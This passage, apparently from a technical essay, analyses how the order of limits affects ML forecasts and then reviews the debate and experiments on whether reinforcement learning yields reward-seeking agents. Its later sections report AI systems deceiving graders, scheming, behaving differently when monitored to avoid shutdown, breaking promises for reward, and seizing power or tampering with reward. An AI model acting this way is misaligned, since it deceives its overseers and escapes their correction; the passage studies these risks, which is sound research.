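Which order gives the better forecast depends on the system. A depot that tries courier B on 3% of days will almost certainly have tried it within 200 days, so sending T to infinity first gives a good forecast. The imaginary StarCraft glitch has odds of one in 10³⁰⁰ per try, so eT stays negligible in any feasible training run. Sending e to zero first therefore gives the accurate forecast for the glitch, although the other order is also mathematically correct.

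If the exploration rate changes during training, the sum of the rates over all steps replaces eT. For the warehouse robot that explored with probability 1/n², this sum stays finite however long training runs, so the robot could miss the best route forever.

### Unlimited computing power with 200 million tokens

"Unlimited computing power" leaves open how a developer uses it. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes a setting with a fixed number of distinct tokens and unbounded computing power. A developer could then make more passes over the text, train a larger model or change the regularization. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) compared several such choices in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, using 200 million tokens of web text.

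The experiments began with a standard recipe with a weight decay of 0.1. A 300-million-parameter model overfit after too many passes over the data. Larger models also overfit, even when the number of passes and the learning rate were retuned for each size, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than the 600-million-parameter one. The best loss on held-out text was 3.75.

They then tuned weight decay as well. The best value rose from 0.8 for the smallest model to 3.2 for the two largest, or 32 times the standard amount. Now each larger model did better than the last, and the losses fitted the formula

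loss = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

where N is the number of parameters in billions. As N goes to infinity, the predicted loss is 3.43.

Another way to use more parameters is to train an ensemble of K independent models and average their logits, the scores that a language model converts into probabilities for the next token. For models with 300 million parameters, the predicted loss as K goes to infinity was 3.34. Three such models were enough to get a loss below 3.43, the prediction for a single model of infinite size.

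Those ensembles used the settings that were best for a single model. When Kim and colleagues chose the settings that were best for an infinite ensemble, the prediction improved to 3.27. The new settings doubled the number of passes and halved the weight decay, which makes each model overfit more, but averaging cancels much of the resulting error. The answer therefore depended on whether they tuned the settings before or after taking the limit.

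Finally, they predicted the loss of an infinite ensemble at each of four model sizes, then extrapolated from those four predictions to infinite model size.

| What goes to infinity | Predicted loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing (best result with the standard recipe) | 3.75 |
| Parameters of a single model | 3.43 |
| Number of 300-million-parameter models | 3.34 |
| The same, with settings chosen for the infinite ensemble | 3.27 |
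| Number of models, then parameters per model | 3.17 |

According to Kim and colleagues, the order of the last two limits does not matter if the loss, with the best settings for each combination of N and K, never rises when one of them increases and the other stays fixed. Both orders then give the same value, the lowest that the loss approaches over all combinations. The fraction t/(t + n) fails this condition because it rises with t and falls with n. The exploration formula also fails it, because more steps raise the probability while a smaller e lowers it.

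The standard recipe also violates the condition, because its loss rises beyond 600 million parameters. No experiment with tuned regularization showed a violation, but the condition also has to hold for every size larger than those tested. The condition covers only the loss on ordinary text, not behaviour on unusual inputs.

These predictions are extrapolations from models of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For a single model, extrapolating to unlimited size changes the predicted loss only slightly, since the formula already gives 3.47 at 1.4 billion parameters. Repeating the fit with three random seeds changed the limit by at most 0.02. The joint figure of 3.17 is less certain, because it comes from fitting a curve with three adjustable constants to four numbers that are themselves extrapolations. Kim and colleagues advise taking such limits with "a grain of salt". They estimate that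 the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match the joint limit, and 3.75 times as much to match the best ensemble they trained, which had five models of 1.4 billion parameters each.

The choice of recipe would matter much less if data were unlimited too. Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison with up to 1.6 billion tokens and extrapolated three of the recipes to infinite data. The predicted losses ranged from 1.89 to 1.96, a gap of 0.07, whereas the gap between the best and worst recipes at 200 million tokens was 0.58. Someone who takes the limit of infinite data first would conclude that weight decay and ensembles hardly matter, which would mislead a developer who is running out of text.

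### Settings that have to change with scale

Kim and colleagues' result depends on retuning weight decay as models grow. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, show what happens to recipes that keep it fixed. They followed Lovelace and colleagues' formula for repeated text to larger budgets. With 100 million distinct tokens, the best predicted loss for a given budget starts to rise somewhere around 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ operations. (A developer could avoid this by leaving part of the budget unspent.)

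In Baron and colleagues' own experiments, the best weight decay was roughly proportional to

N^0.40 · R^0.66 / U^0.87

where N is the number of parameters, R the number of passes and U the number of distinct tokens. A model ten times as large therefore needs about 2.5 times the weight decay. With this rule and ensembles, the loss kept falling as the budget grew. It was below 3.20 at 10²⁰ operations, while the older recipe never got below 3.35. They tested their rules on budgets up to 12 times as large as those used to fit them, which is a more direct check than an extrapolation to infinity.

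### More training needs more models

Ensembles also provide a case in which one order of limits leads to disaster and the other does not. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, analysed an ensemble of E simple models, each of which learns a weighted sum of N fixed random features. All the models train on the same P examples, with N equal to P and no noise in the answers. After training time τ, the expected test loss is

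shared(τ) + [single(τ) − shared(τ)]/E

Here single(τ) is the expected squared error of one model, and shared(τ) is the expected product of two different models' errors on the same input. Late in training, single(τ) grows in proportion to √τ, while shared(τ) approaches a constant. If training time goes to infinity with any fixed number of models, the loss grows without bound. If the number of models goes to infinity first, averaging removes the growing part, and the loss approaches the constant as training time increases.

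The best joint rate depends on how quickly shared(τ) settles. In one of the cases they consider, it falls towards the constant as 1/√τ. Ignoring constants, the loss above the limit is then about

1/√τ + √τ/E

which is lowest when τ = E. An ensemble of 100 models should train for 100 units of time, which leaves an excess loss of 0.2. If it trained for a million units, the excess would be about 10. In other cases, the best training time grows as E^(2/3) or stops growing altogether.

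The loss grows without limit only at N = P, but ensembles also had an advantage in language models. With 100 million tokens and no weight decay, four models of 85 million parameters reached a loss 0.16 lower than one model of twice the width, for the same training budget. Ensembles also benefited from more passes over the data. On Yang and colleagues' fitted curve, the best stopping point for four models is about 45% later than for one.

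### Parameters, examples and training steps

The ratio of parameters to examples also matters in ordinary regression. Suppose a linear model has d weights and learns by least squares from n examples, where n is larger than d + 1. If the inputs are independent and normally distributed, and the answers are a linear function of them plus noise of variance σ², the expected excess error on new inputs is exactly

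σ² · d/(n − d − 1)

With d fixed, this goes to zero as n goes to infinity. If d and n go to infinity together with d/n fixed at r, it goes to σ² · r/(1 − r).

| Parameters per example (r) | Excess error, as a multiple of the noise |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 99 |

Unlimited data removes the estimation error only if the number of examples grows faster than the number of weights. A billion examples are therefore little help to a model with 990 million weights. With more weights than examples, many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly, as in the two-weight model.

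*A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024) added training time to this kind of analysis. In its model, the right answer is a sum of many patterns, and training learns the most prominent ones first. After t steps with N parameters and P examples, the network has learned roughly the first k patterns, where k is the smallest of t^(1/b), N and P. The remaining loss is roughly k^−(a−1), except on very easy tasks. The constant b describes how quickly the patterns become less prominent, and a describes how quickly they become less important to the answer.

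Take a = 1.5 and b = 1.25, the values used in simulations, and a network with 10,000 parameters trained for a million steps on a million examples. Ignoring constants, a million steps are enough to learn about 63,000 patterns, so the network's size is the bottleneck and the loss is about 0.01. A network ten times as large would reach a loss of about 0.004, and training time would then be the bottleneck. Even an infinitely large network would not reduce the loss further without longer training.

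In this model, the loss goes to zero in whatever order the three quantities go to infinity, but how fast it falls depends on their relative rates of growth. If data are plentiful, the number of steps should grow as N^b. A developer with 1,000 times the computing power would then train a network about 22 times as large for about 46 times as many steps.

Training time also affects how well the infinite-width limit describes a finite network. Early in training, the extra loss due to finite size shrinks as 1/N, so quadrupling the network's size cuts it to a quarter. Late in training, it shrinks as N^−(a−1), so with a = 1.5, quadrupling the size only halves it. A network that matches the infinite limit early in training may therefore not match it later.

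Bordelon and colleagues found that ensembles used computing power less effectively than larger models did, whereas Kim and colleagues concluded the opposite. Averaging small models removes the random differences between them, but the average still misses patterns that all of them are too small to learn. Those missed patterns are the main problem when data are plentiful. With only 200 million tokens, Kim and colleagues' models gained little from extra size, so reducing the random differences helped more. Bordelon and colleagues' theory also assumes fixed features, but they found that networks that learn features can improve at a different rate.

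### Width and training time

In the kernel limit, where width goes to infinity and the features never change, the order can determine which answer a network gives. Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification*, studied this using a very simple network. In its two-layer version, the output is

(u₁² − v₁²)x₁ + (u₂² − v₂²)x₂

and every u and v starts at the same value, α. A larger α pushes the network towards the kernel limit. So does greater width, since making the network k times as wide has the same effect as multiplying α by √k.

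Suppose the only training example is (2, 1), with the right answer "yes", which the network gives when its output is positive. The loss is exp(−output), which behaves like the logistic loss once the network is confident. If training uses infinitely small steps, the total weights on the two inputs are

w₁ = 2α² sinh(2s) and w₂ = 2α² sinh(s)

where sinh is the hyperbolic sine and s grows from zero without limit as training continues. Early on, w₁ is about twice w₂, as the kernel limit predicts. Later the ratio grows without limit, until the network effectively uses only the first input. On the new input (−1, 3), it therefore answers "yes" at first and "no" once w₁ exceeds 3w₂. Solving for that moment gives a training loss of exp(−15.65α²).

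| Starting value α | Training loss at which the answer changes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | about 10⁻²⁷ |
| 4 | about 10⁻¹⁰⁹ |
| 10 | about 10⁻⁶⁸⁰ |

The network outputs "yes" forever if α goes to infinity first, but "no" for every α if training time goes to infinity first. It gets its training example right in both cases. At α = 10, a standard 64-bit number could not represent the loss at which the output changes.

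Moroshko and colleagues proved that, for a network of this type with D layers, the kernel description breaks down when the loss falls to about exp(−c·α^D), for some constant c. In their simulations, some of the behaviour predicted for endless training appeared only at losses well below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. At realistic losses and starting values, neither limit described the network well.

With the squared error loss, the order of the limits makes no difference. A network with a large α fits the data after only slight changes to its weights, and the weights then stop changing, so the network never leaves the kernel regime. With the exponential loss, the weights never stop growing.

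For networks that do learn features, standard bounds let the gap between a finite network and the infinite one grow exponentially with training time. If the gap is at most e^t/√n for a network of width n, for example, a width of a million guarantees a gap below 1 only until t = 6.9, and a width of a trillion only until t = 13.8. Glasgow, Wu and Bruna (2025), in *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time*, proved that for problems where the answer depends on a single weighted sum of the inputs, a width that grows only polynomially with the number of inputs keeps the two networks close throughout training.

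Glasgow and Bruna (2026), in *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks*, give a more general condition. If the infinite network's loss falls faster than 1/t², a finite network can reach a loss of ε with numbers of neurons, examples and training steps that grow only polynomially with 1/ε and the number of inputs. A forecaster can then use the infinite network to predict even long training runs, after checking that its loss falls fast enough.

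### Width and depth

A network can also grow in depth, by adding layers. Zhang and Hayou (October 2026) proved in *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks* that, for one family of networks, the limit is the same whether width and depth go to infinity in either order or together at any relative rate. These networks are linear, meaning that the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, and residual, meaning that each layer adds a correction to the output of the previous one. With L layers, each correction is multiplied by 1/√L to keep the total from growing without bound as L grows.

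The proof covers any fixed number of training steps with gradient clipping, a common technique that limits the size of each update. The network's output differs from its limiting value by at most

C · (1/√n + 1/√L)

where n is the width. The difference is a root-mean-square average over random initial weights. Because both terms shrink separately, only the smaller of n and L has to be large. The constant C may depend on the number of steps, however, so the result doesn't allow training time to go to infinity as well.

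Without clipping, the answer depends on what "converges" means. The probability of a noticeable deviation from the limit still goes to zero as width and depth grow. But at any fixed width, the expected square of the output after a single training step goes to infinity as depth grows. Both can be true because very rare initial weights produce very large outputs. For example, if an output is L with probability 1/L and zero otherwise, it is almost always zero for large L, but its expected square is L. So even if nearly all training runs approach some limit, the average harm could still be large if a few go very badly wrong.

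Zhang and Hayou also trained networks along five paths, with ratios ranging from a depth twice the width to a width 20 times the depth, and the outputs approached a common value. They saw the same pattern with five nonlinear activation functions, although their proof doesn't cover those networks. Earlier work found that the order does matter for some other ways of scaling a network.

### What an argument has to state

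"A sufficiently large network trained for long enough" can mean either that for every network size there is some training time after which a behaviour appears, or that for every training time there is some size beyond which it appears. In Moroshko and colleagues' network, the answer is "no" at any fixed size after enough training, and "yes" for any fixed training time if the network is large enough. Neither result is enough to predict how a particular network will behave after a particular training run.

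Anyone making the argument therefore has to name every quantity that grows and say how fast each grows relative to the others. If they take the limits one after another, they have to give the order and explain why real training resembles that order. They also have to say which settings stay fixed, since a forecast that assumes weight decay stays at 0.1 differs from one that assumes it is retuned. The most useful result is often the boundary between the two regimes, such as eT = 1 for exploration, because a developer can compare it with an actual training run.

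The order of limits also matters in arguments about goals. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' maze example, training rules out the mouse that always runs to the corner if the permitted shortfall in reward goes to zero before the share of mazes with the cheese elsewhere does. If that share goes to zero first, training can still produce that mouse.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues' formula for the odds in favour of a simple solution over a more accurate one is c · ln n − g · n, where n is the number of examples and g is the accurate solution's advantage per example. If g stays fixed as n grows, the accurate solution wins. But if g shrinks as 1/n, the accurate solution's total advantage, g · n, stays at 1 while c · ln n keeps growing, so the simple solution wins.

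## Does any limit produce an agent that seeks reward?

Some of the main warnings about advanced AI assume that enough reinforcement learning will produce a reward-seeker, a system that chooses actions because it expects reward for them. Ajeya Cotra gives a detailed argument of this kind in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022). She imagines a company that trains a model called Alex with human feedback on many different tasks, until Alex can do scientific research on its own. The table lists the steps of her argument and the idealization behind each.

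| Step | What it needs |
|---|---|
| 1. Training makes behaviour that earns more reward more likely | No limit, but the policy has to try the behaviour |
| 2. Human judges make systematic mistakes, so deceiving them sometimes earns more than honesty | No limit. This is a claim about the reward |
| 3. Alex understands how people train and judge it, so it can find and exploit those mistakes | Large capacity and varied data |
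| 4. A policy that aims at reward scores at least as well as any other | Nearly perfect knowledge of the reward process, and no cost for reasoning about it |
| 5. Enough training finds a policy with the highest score | Unlimited steps with full exploration, or a global optimum |
| 6. Alex therefore aims at reward | No policy with a different aim may tie for the highest score. None of the five idealizations guarantees this |

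Cotra qualifies step 6. She expects Alex to "play the training game", which means looking safe at all times while deceiving its judges whenever that helps it. But she allows that Alex might do this for reward or for some other motive, and argues that seizing power would eventually be its best strategy either way.

In her *Appendices* to the essay, she puts the burden of proof on people who reject step 5. She writes that anyone who expects a powerful model not to play the training game is implicitly claiming to know a specific way that gradient descent consistently falls short. To change her mind, researchers could take a model that recognizes red, reward it for approaching red objects, correctly predict that it will approach purple ones instead, and make many more successful predictions like this. She therefore assumes by default that training reaches the global optimum. But researchers already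 know that training consistently falls short of it in one way, because training can't reinforce actions the policy never tries.

### Turner's reply

Alex Turner built his answer on this point in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward over finishing the task when it can have only one. He imagines someone training an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to it, and those are probably about rubbish and bins. The AI may later learn what the button does, but its training has never strengthened the thought of getting someone to press it, so Turner sees no reason for the AI to seize the button.

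Turner also considers the convergence theorems, which imply that if a drug on the other side of the world gave a huge reward, value iteration would eventually send the agent there to take it. The theorems require the agent to try every action, and a real agent that did so would soon kill itself. Turner argues that, for the same reason, a real agent won't explore taking over its own reward, so the theorems don't apply "even in spirit".

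Turner's other objection holds even at a global optimum. Suppose an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is always the only red object around. Selecting for reward then selects just as strongly for reaching the goal and for reaching red things. Turner adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that pursue genetic fitness as such.

The exploration argument works well for actions that are rare or disastrous, like the warehouse robot's trip to the basement. It is weaker when a developer trains in simulation and can undo every disaster, and it doesn't cover mistakes in the reward that turn up during ordinary work. The selection argument requires that reaching the goal always coincides with getting reward. If the two diverge even occasionally during training, an agent that seeks the goal and one that seeks reward no longer earn equal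 reward.

### Small errors in the reward

Paul Christiano criticized this weakness in a comment on Turner's essay. He argued that unless developers are extraordinarily careful, the reward will differ slightly from the intended task throughout training. An agent could then learn from ordinary episodes, without exotic exploration, that aiming at reward gets more reward. He thinks a solution's lower loss is a strong initial reason to expect gradient descent to find it. He also doubts the comparison with evolution, because he thinks people do want thriving grandchildren and would want them more after further selection.

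Suppose a customer-service model answers 10,000 complaints. In 95% of cases, the reply that solves the problem gets the top rating of 1. In the other 5%, raters give that reply 0.8 and give 1 to a reply that merely sounds confident. A model that always solves the problem averages 0.99. If the model gives the merely confident reply 1% of the time, it will do so in about five of those 500 cases, and training can reinforce that behavior.

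This counts against a model that cares only about solving problems, but other models besides reward-seekers can get a perfect score. If the 500 cases all involve angry customers, a model that solves problems and habitually sounds confident with angry people also averages 1. Christiano's argument therefore works only if the errors are too varied for any manageable set of habits to cover. He conceded something close to this in a later exchange with Richard Ngo about Cotra's essay. He wrote that optimizing reward may do little better than various mixtures of heuristics, so a strong prediction requires either making very uncertain claims about the details or taking the limit.

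Lukas Finnveden, another commenter on the essay, distinguished two cases. In the first, reward matches the task almost perfectly except when the AI seizes control of the reward itself, and he found it plausible that an agent could keep valuing the task. In the second, reward always deviates slightly from the task. For instance, if human ratings supply the reward, an AI can almost always score slightly higher by working out which action the rater will prefer. He thought it less plausible that an agent would keep valuing the task in that case.

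The alignment researcher Steve Byrnes replied that this holds only if other things are equal, since regularization could favour a policy with slightly lower reward. For example, under the KL penalty used in training language models, an extra reward of Δ multiplies the odds of an answer by exp(Δ/β) at the optimum, where β is the penalty weight. If taking the rater into account earns an extra 0.01 in every conversation and β is 0.1, the odds rise by only about 11%. If the reference model did this in 1% of conversations, the trained model would do it in about 1.1%, however long training lasted.

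### Agents that protect their values

Byrnes also described how an agent could keep valuing the task even though the reward is imperfect. Early in training, reward and task completion may go together so closely that an agent could come to want either or both. If it happens to want task completion, and then becomes intelligent and aware of its situation, it may deliberately avoid situations where the two differ, because being rewarded there would change what it wants. He compared this to his own avoidance of highly addictive drugs.

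In a similar example from Turner, an agent has a history of getting raspberries, each worth a reward of 1, and now faces a maze containing a blueberry worth 100. If it got the blueberry, training would make it pursue blueberries and neglect raspberries. An agent that foresees this and cares about raspberries would stay out of the maze, so its exploration rate there would fall to zero. In terms of the order of limits described earlier, the exploration rate goes to zero before the number of steps goes to infinity.

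One critic answered that an agent able to predict how a reward will change it can also predict the reward, so any sensible planning agent would take the blueberry. A defender replied that an agent can predict the reward without preferring it, because planning agents often choose plans using a learned estimate of value, which may still be higher for raspberries. The critic expected the planning program EfficientZero to get the blueberry, since its updates would correct that estimate, but reported no test of this.

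Another commenter noticed that Hubinger and colleagues' work on mesa-optimizers seems to imply the opposite, that the agent gets blueberries *in order to* protect its love of raspberries. Byrnes attributed the difference to the learning rule. If training selects whole policies at the end of each episode, as evolution selects organisms, a policy that wants to survive unchanged should collect as much reward as it can. If learning happens during the episode and strengthens particular desires, the agent should avoid rewards that would strengthen desires it doesn't want. Assuming "enough training" therefore leads to opposite predictions for the same agent unless the forecaster also specifies the learning rule.

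Byrnes's mechanism also depends on timing. If reward and task differ in 5% of episodes and the agent becomes aware of its training after 10,000 episodes, it has already been through about 500 in which they differ. The mechanism works best for rare differences that the agent can anticipate, such as an opportunity to take over the reward system. Byrnes doesn't offer it as a safety measure, because an agent could protect the wrong values just as well.

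### Simple learning rules and reward-tracking algorithms

In 2023, Turner added a note limiting his essay to policy gradient methods that don't build a model of the environment. A participant in a later debate objected that such methods can still train a network that models the environment and pursues reward within it.

The participant's example is a machine with two arms, only one of which gives a high reward. If that is the left arm, a network with no memory learns to choose left. If someone then swaps the arms, it keeps choosing left until further training slowly changes its choice. A recurrent network that sees its past choices and rewards, and has trained through many swaps, switches arms after a few failures, even with its weights frozen.

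Suppose the good arm gives a reward 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, and there is a 1% chance that someone has just swapped them. Each failure on the arm that was good multiplies the odds of a swap by 0.8/0.2 = 4. Three failures in a row raise the probability of a swap to 39% and a fourth to 72%, so the best policy changes arms after the fourth. The learning rule that produced the network does not perform this calculation. Mikulik and colleagues' meta-trained networks closely matched Bayes-optimal bandit players, which is experimental evidence that training can produce this kind of behaviour.

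The example shows that a simple learning rule can produce a system that tracks reward, but its conditions favour that result. The network receives the reward as an input, and the rewarded action keeps changing, so a fixed habit scores badly. The game also has no task apart from collecting reward, so it doesn't show whether the network would choose reward over a task, which is what Turner's definition concerns.

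### What "reward" means outside training

Ngo doubted that policies would learn reward as a goal before they learned much else. In his exchange with Christiano, he pointed out that a policy sees text or video during an episode but usually doesn't see its reward. He compared this to people, who find it easier to care about children than about genes. If training went on long enough, the policy might converge on reward anyway. But he guessed that superhuman systems would exist well before then, and would already have killed everyone, solved alignment or begun to interfere with their own training.

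He also questioned what the goal would mean once training ended. A system that wanted reward might prioritize getting its conversations into the training data, since they would otherwise earn no reward, and people would probably notice. Christiano answered that training selects against this behaviour, because an agent that gives up reward to get into the training data does worse on the episodes that developers actually use. He expected the system to act as if the current episode were in training and maximize the reward it would then receive. Ngo objected that an agent might hear from a trusted source that developers will train on the episode only if the agent misbehaves badly. An agent that maximizes reward assuming its episode is used would then have to misbehave. Christiano replied that developers would give the misbehaviour a low reward, so training would teach the agent to ignore its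 effect on which episodes they choose.

Christiano and Ngo disagreed about how AI systems would behave in situations that training doesn't cover. A number stored on a server, a rater's approval and the reinforcement of the system's own behaviour may coincide in every training episode but diverge in deployment. No amount of training on those episodes determines which of them a "reward-seeker" would go on seeking. Christiano thought that nearly all the plausible versions of reward-seeking lead to similar dangers, and that developers would train away the ones that visibly misbehave. He put the chance that AI systems would seize power to get reward at around 50%. Ngo thought any drive for power was more likely to come from goals closer to the tasks themselves.

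### Why optimality doesn't reveal a motive

An optimal policy is a pattern of behaviour. Like the lookup table and the search procedure, a reward-seeker and a system devoted to its task are the same policy if they always give the same answers, so if one is optimal, both are. Unlimited steps, data and capacity can narrow down the behaviour but not the reason for it. Hubinger's definition of outer alignment extends optimality to deployment, but this doesn't distinguish the two systems either, because it only adds inputs on which their answers agree.

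Turner's definition of a reward optimizer is easier to satisfy because it refers only to choices. If training repeatedly offers the agent reward without doing the task, the agent tries that option, and training converges to a global optimum, then the resulting policy chooses reward over the task in such situations. It therefore counts as a reward optimizer in those situations, even if it is a lookup table. Turner argues, based on how agents explore, that training will not contain enough of these choices. Whether a limit can produce a reward-seeker therefore depends on whether the definition requires only the behaviour or also the motive. A limit can produce the behaviour if the training distribution includes cases where reward and the task conflict, but it cannot produce the motive.

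AIXI, an apparent exception, picks actions by calculating their expected reward, but Hutter built that calculation into its definition, so it isn't a result of training. Turner accepts that AIXI maximizes reward but denies that it is the limit of any real system trained by reinforcement learning.

*Training Natural Schemers* (2026) describes an experiment in which similar behaviour had different apparent motives. The researchers used documents and examples to give a language model certain traits, and compared it with a control model that had practised only with tools and had learned what oversight leads to. Another language model read both models' reasoning in episodes where they complied with company policy. When monitored, the control mostly complied because it was the policy, while the altered model mostly complied to avoid being shut down, so that it could go on helping users. Without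 monitoring, the control still complied in some episodes, but the altered model never did. Reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance but not scheming still widened the altered model's gap between monitored and unmonitored behaviour. Because the researchers had planted the traits beforehand, the result doesn't show how often such motives arise by themselves.

### Fitness-seekers

In the behavioral selection model, which Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris published in December 2025, a motive is fit if the actions it leads to in training cause that motive to have influence over the system's behaviour in deployment. Three kinds of motive can be about equally fit. A fitness-seeker wants that influence itself, or a close cause of it, such as reward. A schemer wants the influence as a means to some further goal. A "kludge" is a collection of narrower drives, such as pleasing users and writing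 code that passes the known tests, that together produce the same behaviour.

Which of them emerges then depends on inductive bias. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) argues that training might favour a single goal that applies everywhere over a kludge, because more episodes reinforce the single goal. A schemer also has to keep working out that being selected serves its long-term goal. If that reasoning never affects training, it might gradually disappear, leaving a fitness-seeker. These guesses are plausible, but nobody has derived them from a property of gradient descent.

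Even among fitness-seekers, reward on the whole episode isn't a privileged goal. Many algorithms reinforce an action according to its return, the discounted sum of the rewards that follow:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

If the only reward comes at the end of the episode, as is standard for language models, an agent that wants a high return for each action behaves like one that wants a high reward for the episode. When rewards come at several steps, the two agents can behave differently. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 3 now or 4 one step later, and the discount factor γ is 0.7. The delayed reward adds only 2.8 to the action's return, so training reinforces taking 3, although taking 4 would give the episode a higher total reward.

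A third type, the influence-seeker, tries to be the system that developers deploy, and gives up reward if necessary. Redwood Research proposes distinguishing these types with an "honest test", in which developers truthfully offer a model full control of its own training inside an isolated computer. A pure episode-reward seeker should set its reward to the maximum. An influence-seeker should decline, because accepting would reveal it and lead developers to replace it. The test fails if the model doesn't believe the offer, and training against the models that accept may leave behind models that hide their motives better.

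This approach uses the global optimum only to rule out motives that score badly, not to infer which motive an agent will have. It assumes that selection is strong enough to remove those motives and that nothing prevents training from reaching the ones that score well. Its proponents acknowledge that it leaves out how a system's goals might change when the system thinks about them, which could matter more than training does.

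### How the number of environments matters

In her *Appendices*, Cotra argues that varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. The more often a model meets unfamiliar situations, the more it probably gains from working out how to score highest in each one instead of relying on habits. A toy model from 2026 expresses this idea in equations. In a share p of training episodes, the system reasons about how to get reward. In the rest it relies on local skill, meaning habits suited to one environment. Its expected reward is

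J = p·r + (1 − p)·l

where r is the average reward of the reward-seeking episodes and l that of the others. Gradient ascent changes the log-odds of reward-seeking, ln(p/(1 − p)), in proportion to p(1 − p)(r − l). Reward-seeking therefore spreads while it earns more than local skill, but very slowly while it is rare, and local skill improves in the meantime.

When training uses several environments, the outcome depends on what carries over between them. If the tendency to seek reward carries over but skill specific to one environment doesn't, each added environment speeds up only reward-seeking. In the model, the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking wins is called the critical diversity, and it rises as the initial share of reward-seeking falls. Simulations with up to 10,000 environments of varying difficulty and similarity showed the same pattern.

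To see how variety interacts with training time, suppose reward-seeking always earns 1 and starts at 1% of episodes. Local skill starts at 0.5 and improves separately in each environment, while all environments share the tendency to seek reward. Both have the same learning rate. Solving the equations gives the time until half of all episodes involve reward-seeking. With a step size of 0.01, one unit of time is 100 steps.

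| Environments | Local skill at that time | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, less about 10⁻⁴⁴ | About 10⁴⁴ |
| 10 | 0.9999 | About 13,000 |
| 100 | 0.64 | About 2.5 |

Endless training produces a reward-seeker in every row, though with one environment no real run would last long enough to produce one. This result depends on exactly how much reward-seeking can earn. If it earned at most 0.99, local skill would eventually overtake it, and endless training would eliminate reward-seeking with any number of environments. But with 100 environments, the reversal would take more than 10¹⁰⁰ units of time, so every real run would still end with a reward-seeker. Here, the number of environments predicts the outcome of a real run much better than the limit of endless steps does.

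The toy model's author doesn't claim that reward-seeking must appear even in infinitely long runs, because a system could memorize a good action for every training situation. The equations also assume that each episode is clearly of one kind or the other and that the two skills never help each other. The author suggests testing the equations first in small language models, where researchers can measure how much each skill transfers.

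### Measurements in frontier models

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, March 2026) examines checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. They come from part of the reinforcement learning that gave o3 its capabilities, before any safety training. "Metagaming" means reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the story of a task. On alignment tests, the share of answers in which the model said it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage of training included no alignment tasks. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the wider rise in metagaming, which also occurred in an environment where the reasoning stayed about the same length.

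Successful cheating remained very rare in the training environments throughout this period, so the model came to reason about graders more often without regularly finding spectacular ways to get reward. This fits Christiano's account better than one in which exploration is the main obstacle. But a model can reason about a grader without pursuing its approval. Written reasoning can also be a poor guide to a model's motives. In one test, the share of answers with metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between the late checkpoint and the released model, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model had changed its motives or stopped writing them down.

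Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. In one set, the grader prefers a certain style of code while users or the developer prefer the opposite, and in the other set the preferences are reversed. Their summary, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines the result as

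grader gap = rate of the style when the grader prefers it − rate when the grader opposes it

The gap ranges from 100 points for a model that always follows the grader to −100 for one that always follows the other party. The method creates conflicts between the two preferences, which usually agree in training.

They used the same method with honesty in place of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a tool it needed for its task.

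| Checkpoint of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completing the task | Broke it when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Across 14 coding tests, the gap in favour of the grader also tended to grow during training, while gaps between other pairs of authorities changed less. As a check, Højmark and colleagues measured a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

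This is better evidence of reward-seeking than a high score or a suspicious line of reasoning, because it shows what the model does when its beliefs about the grader change. It also counts against Turner's expectation that reward would be at most a secondary motive, at least for these checkpoints on these tests. The early checkpoint broke its promise less often under both sets of documents than it had before reading either, probably because both drew attention to honesty. The gap between the two rates is therefore more informative than either rate alone. The strength of the trend also varied between tests, and Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of situation.

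The upward trend comes from one finite training run, so it doesn't establish what endless training would produce. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, in-context learning also grew at first but then faded. The grader gap also doesn't show whether a model values approval for its own sake or seeks it to avoid modification or gain influence later, because both kinds of model would follow the grader in these tests.

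## Reward tampering under each idealization

An agent that seeks reward will still do its task if that is the best way to get reward. Otherwise it may interfere with whatever produces the reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019, revised 2021) defines reward tampering as an agent inappropriately influencing its own reward process. This process includes a reward function, usually a computer program, and the information it reads, such as a camera image. It may also include a way for users to update the program.

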